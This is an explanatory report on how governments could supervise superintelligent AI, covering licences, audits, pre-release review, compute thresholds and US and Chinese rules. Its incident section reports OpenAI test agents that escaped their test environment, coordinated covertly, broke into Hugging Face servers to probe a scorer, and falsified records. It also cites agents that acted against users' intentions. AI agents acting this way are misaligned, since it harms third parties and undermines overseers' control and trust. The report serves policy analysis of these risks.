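# Government supervision of superintelligent AI: licences, expert bodies and independent scientific review

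## What would it mean for a government to supervise superintelligent systems?

Under government supervision of superintelligent AI, a state would monitor the development of the most capable AI systems, examine them for dangers and, in stronger versions of the proposal, refuse permission to those that fail. Supporters want a public body with trained staff to examine AI systems before they go into use, roughly as many countries do for medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors. A few private companies now build the most capable systems and do most of the safety testing themselves.

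In early December 2026, no US federal law required a licence to build or release a superintelligent system. Several bills were before Congress, and the European Union had begun to use its enforcement powers under the AI Act, its general AI law. President Trump had ruled out federal regulation, according to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, although some industry leaders had asked for it. Voters had given Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but add that nobody yet knew what Congress would do.

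### Three meanings of "superintelligence"

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the word to any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. These domains include scientific creativity, planning and social skill, so an AI that far exceeds even the best humans only at chess or mathematics does not qualify. People disagree about whether such a system is near. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, as writing that "superintelligence is arriving", and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as denying that there is any risk of it.

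A legislature cannot simply copy Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because a company has to know before it trains a system whether a law will apply, and nobody can compare an unfinished system with the best humans in every field. Each bill on superintelligence therefore carries its own definition. Laws already in force mostly avoid the word and apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Lawmakers usually identify these models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance and an inspector can check against records. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, while California's frontier AI law of 2025 starts at 10^26. These compute thresholds are an imperfect guide to ability, because a more efficient training method can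 produce an equally capable model that falls below them. Still, a state that waited for proof that a system was superintelligent might begin to supervise it too late, so a law aimed at superintelligence has to cover frontier models that fall short of it.

The US executive branch now uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026, replaced "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in the official language of federal agencies. The legal definition stayed the same. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal commentary, takes that definition from an existing statute, which covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments.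 That includes a spam filter. Statutes, regulations, contracts and grants that already say "AI" keep their wording. The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported.

Trump's stated reason for the change was that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes it as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art, and the two meanings can be confused. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes Kratsios telling the council that his government would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". He meant AI in general, but a listener who knew only Bostrom's sense of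 the word would have heard a much narrower refusal. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by six companies, likewise concerns the models they build now.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

For years the case for supervision relied heavily on forecasts, but by the summer of 2026 there were measurements too. One came from ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself with software tools) must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Going by the figures in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had together solved 700 of the 898 tasks at least once before July. This total includes any success by any model, so it is a poor measure of reliability, but it shows how far the skill had come. OpenAI also found that during a training run that fed into one of its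 research models, agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more often as training went on. Other companies had similar problems. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in May and, as The Decoder reported, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The capabilities would not stay with a few large firms for long, either. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, cites the common estimate that freely downloadable models are three to six months behind.

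In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was running the test, ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards, and the agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that it did not intend to release. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found each other on an improvised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and divided up the work; about 700 joined the attack. Because of a flaw in the test, many had been given impossible tasks. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. No human had directed them to do this, and some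 joined in even though they had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. METR thinks their main aim was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to their search for ready-made answers, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. The effort gained them nothing, because the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, which has since called the episode a "warning shot", connected it to its own models only on 20 July, although one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May.

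### Five instruments, from disclosure to prohibition

Supervision can mean anything from a requirement to file information to a ban. Its forms differ in who must act and when, and above all in what happens if the evidence is unfavourable or unclear.

Disclosure is the least demanding form of supervision. The developer writes down what it knows about a model's dangers, its safety plans or an accident, and files this with an agency or publishes it, typically around release or within a fixed time after an incident. California, for example, requires developers to file information on catastrophic risks from their models, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). The agency does not approve or reject the model. Under a disclosure law, the state can punish a company for filing late or lying, but if the company truthfully describes an alarming model,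 the model can stay in use unless another law lets the state intervene.

In an outside audit, an independent party, usually a private body, checks the developer's claims. The auditor compares the developer's conduct with a standard or with the developer's published promises, perhaps once a year or after a triggering event. What follows a bad report depends on who reads it. A regulator may open a case, a large customer may leave, or nobody may act. Audits can cover work inside the laboratory as well as products. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

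In pre-release review, the state, or testers working for it, can examine the model itself in the weeks before release. The current American example, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, asks for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If reviewers have no further power, they can only warn the developer of any danger they find, and the developer may fix it or release the model anyway. Some proposals, such as one made in November by the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, would give the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Even with that authority, release goes ahead unless the state objects, so the burden of proof falls on officials, who have to find their evidence quickly.

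A licence requirement shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which must show an authority that its system is safe enough. Doubt counts against the application. Until the authority grants a licence, the developer may not train the model (if the licence covers building) or offer it to anyone (if the licence covers release). After a refusal, it can change the system and apply again, or challenge the decision in court. If it goes ahead without a licence, it breaks the law whether or not any harm results.

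Under a prohibition, the legislature decides once for a whole class of systems, ideally before any of them exists, and nobody reviews systems individually. A developer with evidence that its system is safe still can't build it unless the law allows exceptions or lawmakers change it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a ban on superintelligence in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026. The state must then mostly detect violations, since anyone who defies the ban has a strong incentive to build in secret.

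This order ranks the instruments by legal force, which may not match their practical effect. An authority that grants every application supervises less than an auditor whose reports make companies lose business. When an instrument applies can also matter as much as its strength, as the Hugging Face break-in illustrates. The model chiefly responsible was never going to be released, so neither a pre-release review nor a licence for release would have covered it. A licence to build or an audit of internal testing could have. A duty to report accidents would have applied too, but OpenAI could not have reported its own part in the attack for more than a week after it began, because it did not know. A ban on superintelligence would probably not have covered the model at all, because OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither investigation suggests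 that it far exceeded the best humans in all areas.

### Three kinds of expert

Apart from a flat prohibition, these instruments are of little use without people who can interpret the evidence. Proposals often mention "experts" without specifying their powers, which vary widely.

Some examiners are government officials. They often work in an AI institute, a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the American centre CAISI, which became CAISSI in 2026. Officials can work with classified information about weapons and attackers that a university or private firm may never see. They can report their findings directly to whoever has the power to refuse permission, though the institute itself may not have that power, and it may carry out many of its tests under voluntary agreements with developers.

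Outside scientists advise an authority or the public but do not make decisions about particular systems. They keep their university or research posts and sit on a scientific panel, where they assess, for example, whether a test measures what its designers claim or whether a compute threshold still covers the right models. A government can ignore them, though doing so brings some embarrassment if their advice is public. Scientists also give unsolicited advice. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

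Verification can be done by private examiners, either firms or non-profit organisations, that stand between the company and the state. Some proposals would have the state license them as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Without such a licence, they work on whatever terms the developer accepts. For the July investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered and could strike out non-public information, though METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to examine, so they handed much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as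 often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record.

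## How would a licence to build or release such a system work?

METR's investigators worked inside OpenAI with the company's permission, whereas a licensing law would require the developer to get the state's permission before building or releasing a system. OpenAI's chief executive proposed this to Congress in 2023, and legislators have since written bills that would adopt the idea in part or in full.

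### The proposals of 2023

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself out of its developer's control, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued at the same hearing for regulating particular uses of AI instead of licensing the technology itself.

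The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, turned the idea into a short framework that September. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for risky uses, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To be licensed, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict rules on conflicts of interest. The framework did not specify any results that a model itself would have to achieve.

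Much of the reasoning behind licensing comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. It starts from three problems: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once people have access to it, and copies spread fast after a release or a theft. The paper proposes a process for setting safety standards, a duty to register and report so that regulators can see what companies are building, and ways to make companies comply. One of these is to require a licence to release a model widely, or even to develop it. The paper warns that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and proposes reserving licences for activities with a real chance of large-scale harm.

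None of this became law. In December 2024 senators from both parties introduced a bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* in the Department of Commerce, but it was too late in that Congress for it to advance. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

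### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025 with S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill titled the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme for advanced AI. The Energy Department is a plausible choice because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and so already has secure sites, supercomputers and scientists with security clearances. According to CongressDocket, a site that summarises bills, S. 2938 covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary could propose another definition, but only Congress could approve it.

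Participation would be compulsory. On request, a developer would have to hand over whatever the programme needs, including source code, training data and the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that largely determine what the model does. Testers would try to defeat the model's safeguards as skilfully as a sophisticated attacker, partly in classified tests, and would collect data on how likely the system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". CongressDocket's summary of the term includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, serious erosion of civil liberties or markets, and scheming, in which an AI system deceives its designers or operators. The developer would then receive a formal report.

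Under the bill, a company that deployed an advanced system without taking part, or that withheld material, would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum.

Yet no clause in the bill lets the Secretary refuse a release. The developer must take part in the programme and supply what it requests, but its model doesn't have to get a good result. A company could read an alarming report on its model and release the model the next day. S. 2938 therefore creates a compulsory review, backed by a heavy fine, rather than a licence. The bill also sets no deadline for the testers, so it is unclear whether a developer still waiting for its report has "participated". The Secretary could use this ambiguity to hold a model back, or a company could use it to justify releasing one before the report arrives.

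The bar on deployment also does not cover models that stay inside a company, because the U.S. Senate text defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. The duty to take part is broader and applies to anyone who takes steps to start a training run of an advanced system. The programme could therefore have required access to a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, if that model's training had passed the threshold.

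The bill treats licensing as something to study. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and then update it every year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. It would also cover the monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and say whether a new agency or more money was needed. The bill does not ban superintelligence, but the programme would develop options, up to nationalisation, for preventing or managing it if it seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

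There is a good case for this order, because Congress would have test results when it wrote a licensing law, which nobody had in 2023. But the delay could be long, since Congress would have to pass a second law after receiving the plan, and it has been slow with the first. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* page still listed the latest action as the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

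### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 and 24 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Much of the bill is a licensing law. It would permanently ban one class of system and require federal permission for a much larger class that falls outside the ban.

The definition of the banned class changed in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary for the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to that level. This would have included human-level AI, and a prosecutor could have argued that it included products already on sale. The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted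 as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The new wording is still broader than Bostrom's definition, since a small lead over humans in most domains would be enough.

The ban's definition also includes any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government, even if its skills are narrow.

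The bill also prohibits systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", the clause most likely to affect existing models. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds evasion of shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. Casar told reporters that this last item was critical, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. On a literal reading, the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in had at least two of these traits, unauthorised cyberattack and deception.

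It is not entirely clear what the ban would mean for a model with a precursor trait. The sponsors want the new regulator to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from frontier systems and the destruction of superintelligent ones, so a developer might be able to keep the model if it could train the trait out and prove that it was gone.

Above 10^25 training operations, development would stop until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, calls this figure "a hard computational ceiling". Companies would have reason to want the department staffed quickly, because delay, which normally suits a regulated industry, would keep their development above the threshold on hold. New agencies are often slow to start. The Consumer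 Financial Protection Bureau opened in 2011, a year after its founding statute, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until 2013. HK01 reports that the president would name the Secretary. A president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by leaving the post empty, or end it within weeks by choosing someone who would issue undemanding rules.

**Authorisation and approval.** After the pause, permission would come in stages. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), a company would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models at all, and separate approval before deploying each one. Roll Call adds that firms would have to submit plans to the department before development began. The department would also monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", and could order a dangerous one to be cut off from the internet,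 modified or disabled. These powers matter for models that never reach the public, because the final approval applies to public deployment.

**The Advisory Board.** An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice, including on its rules. In the press release, the sponsors promise "the most knowledgeable scientists in our country". The Secretary would make the decisions, and neither the summary nor the press release mentions a veto for the board or a duty on the Secretary to explain why he rejected its advice. Nor do they say who would appoint the members or for how long. If the Secretary chose them and could dismiss them, their independence would depend on how much criticism he tolerated. A general statute on federal advisory committees would offer some protection, since it calls for balanced membership and, as a rule,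 open meetings.

**Penalties.** Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. HK01 reports a ten-year bar from the industry for employees who are not decision-makers. A company could lose its authorisation, assets and intellectual property. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution, in which the company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business. Courts would probably rarely dissolve a firm whose models hospitals and ministries rely on. The power to disconnect or modify a system is milder and likely to matter more day to day.

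The requirement of recklessness matters because a developer may build a banned model by accident. Anderljung and his co-authors warned that abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, so a company with a valid authorisation for an advanced model could find that it has built a banned one. Its managers might avoid prison, but the department would still supervise the model's destruction.

Casar rejects relying only on auditors paid by the companies, whereas approaches such as the FRONTIER Act work through disclosure and audits. He argued in MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* that if chief executives sign statements that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, there ought to be a federal agency for it, as there was for nuclear weapons. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that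 "a more measured approach is necessary".

When the bill appeared, the Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democratic victory in November improved its chances, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a co-sponsor in the House, urged her party to make a pause its first priority when the new Congress opens. Both versions were still in committee after the election, and like S. 2938 they lapse when the old Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Landes points out that Ansari is making three separate demands, for a pause, a regulator and a ban. Congress could create the department and its approval process without the ban, and might more easily find a majority for that alone.

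### Where a compute threshold falls

Both bills use training compute to decide which developers they cover, but their lines are a factor of ten apart. A common rule of thumb shows what that means in practice. Training a language model takes about

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to correct it.

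Training a model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10^11) on 15 trillion tokens of data (1.5 × 10^13) would take about 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. This is above a threshold of 10^25 and well below one of 10^26, so the Sanders–Casar pause would stop the project, while S. 2938 would not even require the developer to submit the model for testing. With a model of the same size, the developer could get under the lower threshold by cutting the training data to about 8 trillion tokens, and would need about 83 trillion to reach the higher one.

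The law's wording on how to count parameters also matters. Many current models contain several sub-networks and use only some of them for any one token, so engineers count only the "active" parameters when estimating training compute. If the model in the example had two trillion parameters, 200 billion of them active, a careless inspector who multiplied by the total would get 1.8 × 10^26 and place the model above both thresholds.

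An inspector can also check a developer's figure by counting chips. If 10,000 processors each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the example run of 1.8 × 10^25 operations takes 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days. A run of that size would show up in purchase records, electricity bills and cloud invoices.

Compute, however, becomes a worse measure of danger every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (with a range of roughly five to fourteen months). If this rate still holds, a developer could match the example model eight months later with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the lower line, and an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. A small model can also learn from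 the answers of a large one. With 20 billion parameters and the same 15 trillion tokens, the small model would need only 1.8 × 10^24 operations of its own, and it would fall outside both bills unless the law also counted the large model's compute. Developers can raise performance further by letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem, which a limit on training compute does not capture.

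A fixed threshold for training compute also covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and GPT-4, from 2023, was probably among the first. A pause on training above that level would stop companies from training new models weaker than those they already sell.

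Legislators still use compute because a developer can calculate it from a plan, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until after training. A compute threshold also exempts nearly all universities and small firms, which could not afford to reach it. If the threshold only decides who must apply, it need not be a good measure of danger. Under S. 2938, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have to complete some paperwork and a few weeks of testing. The bill's permanent plan must also take account of improvements in algorithmic efficiency. The threshold's accuracy matters more under the Sanders–Casar pause, which would stop every project above 10^25 whatever its risk.

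### Prior approval in China

China has operated a form of prior approval since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officially this is a "filing", a lighter category in Chinese law than a licence, but in practice the provider applies to the regulator's provincial office, gives officials access to try the model, and waits while the provincial office passes the case to the national one for a result. The procedure is simpler for a company that builds its product on a model another company has registered. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302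 services.

The system can process so many applications because it has a concrete pass mark. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, infringement of privacy and breaches of commercial secrecy. The provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions across these risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a provider can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. Inspectors also look at samples of the training data. A national standard with much the same requirements took effect in November 2025.

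These tests cover what a chatbot says, especially on politically sensitive subjects. TC260-003 mentions deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as matters for attention, but sets no pass mark for them. The Interim Measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so an internal model like OpenAI's would not have needed approval. China's experience shows that a state can examine hundreds of AI services before release without halting its industry. It offers much less guidance on superintelligence, because the regulator reviews models only before public release and judges them by their answers.

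### What would count as safe enough?

A developer that bears the burden of proof needs to know what it must prove. China's regulator tells applicants what to prove about the risks it cares about. The American bills mostly leave this for a future official to decide. S. 2938 provides for measuring how likely a system is to cause an adverse incident but doesn't set an acceptable likelihood. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department write the rules after it opens.

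The list of precursor characteristics is the closest thing to a standard in either bill, because it sets out abilities that an approved model must not have. But it may be impossible to meet if taken literally. Almost any capable language model can deceive a human when asked to play a liar, and a model with enough knowledge of biology to help a vaccine laboratory could also be of some use to a weapons programme. The department would have to set a threshold for each item, specifying how much help counts, to whom, how often and under what kind of pressure.

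Suppose the regulator decided that a model may take a certain dangerous action in at most one of 10,000 uses. By a statistical rule of thumb, if testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. They would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 10,000, and about three million for 1 in a million. The result would apply only to situations like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. China's standard lets a chatbot answer one in twenty of the questions it should refuse. A regulator might accept that rate for offensive text, but the limit would have to be far lower for instructions that could start an epidemic, and testers would need proportionally more trials.

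When a developer applies for a licence to build, there is no model to test yet, so the department would have to judge a plan: how capable the developer expects the system to be, how it will keep the system contained, and who can stop the training run and on what evidence. The forecast of the system's ability may be wrong, so it makes sense for the licence to be conditional. It could allow training up to a certain point, require tests there, and let the developer continue only if the results match the forecast. Neither the sponsors' summary nor their press release sets out such stages, although the department could presumably write them into its rules.

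One reason to leave the standard to a regulator is that Congress works slowly, and a number it wrote into a statute in 2027 might be useless by 2029. Another is that nuclear and drug regulators already fill in most of the technical detail themselves. But those regulators inherited decades of accidents, trials and engineering data, while a Department of Artificial Intelligence would begin with a few years of tests that the companies mostly designed. The developers have not set a clear standard either. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if a technology outpaced their safeguards, but each company would itself judge when that had happened.

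An open standard also makes licensing decisions vulnerable in court. A refused developer would sue, and since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. They would decide for themselves what "exceeds human cognitive performance" means, including whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, and how many domains count as "most". Because prison sentences depend on the same words, defendants would also argue that the law gave them no fair warning of what it prohibited. Congress could reduce these risks without setting any technical number by stating in the statute what level of risk to the public is intolerable, requiring the department to publish the tests it will use to judge applications, and specifying that a model fails if the evidence is inconclusive. Without such provisions, the same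 law could produce an almost complete ban under one Secretary and routine approval under the next.

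## Can the state inspect models without licensing them?

Officials can inspect a model without first deciding what counts as safe enough. They need access, time and some idea of what to test for, and they can let the developer decide whether to release the model. The United States has had a voluntary arrangement of this kind since June 2026, and several members of Congress want a compulsory one.

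### Executive Order 14409

Donald Trump returned to office promising to free AI from government constraints, yet by May 2026 his staff were preparing to vet the most powerful models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) traces the change to models that find software security flaws unusually quickly, starting with Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly made that decision after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

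The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for this decision while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners, who might include operators of power grids or hospitals, then have time to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

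Every step is voluntary for the developer, which can decline to ask, refuse access or offer only a week of it, since 30 days is the maximum. The developer also decides what to do about the results. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for developing or releasing a model. This prevents an agency from citing the order as authority for such a requirement, though it doesn't prevent Congress from creating one.

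A company still has reasons to take part. NSA testers know how foreign hackers work, so they may find a weakness that the developer's own staff missed. A firm that sells to the government also benefits from good relations with it. But these reasons are least persuasive to a developer that expects a bad result.

The test also covers only cyber skills. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus, or that deceives its own developer, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

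On 4 August, three days after the 60 days ran out, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington to review a draft of the framework. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would show the details only to companies that might take part. Some smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them and attackers could learn from them. That reason does not apply to the procedure, so the government could publish who tests a model, for how long, and whether a model now on sale went through the process.

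The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff and do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

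### The bills for compulsory review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, welcomed the order on the day Trump signed it but complained in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth". On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The Act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

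The bill would do more than let the government inspect models. According to MeriTalk, a developer could generally deploy a model only after implementing the NSA's recommendations. If the NSA recommended a stronger filter on biology questions, for example, the developer would have to add one. The NSA could in effect refuse permission by recommending against deployment, if the regulations allowed it to do so. The Commerce Department would write those regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA.

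Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed two versions of compulsory access. In July he introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would have to register its frontier models and give the NSA each model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. The fine for failing to comply would start at $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, or at least $36.5 million a year, which a large developer could treat as a cost of doing business. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, sets a minimum fine ten times as high.

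S. 5061 also avoids the compute threshold. It defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). This definition would cover a small, efficient model that a compute limit misses, but a careless developer might never run the tests that show whether its model qualifies.

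Warner's other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with access to models 45 days before release. With 45 days instead of 21, testers might have time to find a weakness, wait for the developer to repair it, and test the repaired model. Access alone would not give the board power over the release. The defunct Senate bill of December 2024 would have created a review office and also banned the deployment of risky models, according to the entry *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals.

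Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected to government review of this kind on 29 September and said he preferred "independent judges". His view will count for less from January, when the new Democratic majority takes over the Senate's committees. Reviewers outside government could be harder for a president to pressure, particularly one who wanted to punish a company or help a friend's. But someone would have to appoint and pay them, and if the companies did, the reviewers could face pressure from the companies instead. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers assess their models but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The lack of clearances is easier to fix, because the government could grant more.

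### What happens when the reviewer is late

The American AI Security Act allows deployment if the government fails to finish its review on time. An understaffed NSA could therefore miss the deadline and let a model be deployed without anyone having judged it safe.

Suppose developers submit 40 models a year, counting substantial modifications, and the NSA has two teams that each need 30 days per model. The teams can finish about 24 reviews a year, so 16 models would reach the market without a complete review. The 30-day extension would help if a busy month were followed by a quiet one, but not if the NSA were permanently short of reviewers. If the NSA's silence counted as refusal, the same 16 models would still be waiting at the end of the year. Clearing them would take eight months, during which new submissions would keep arriving.

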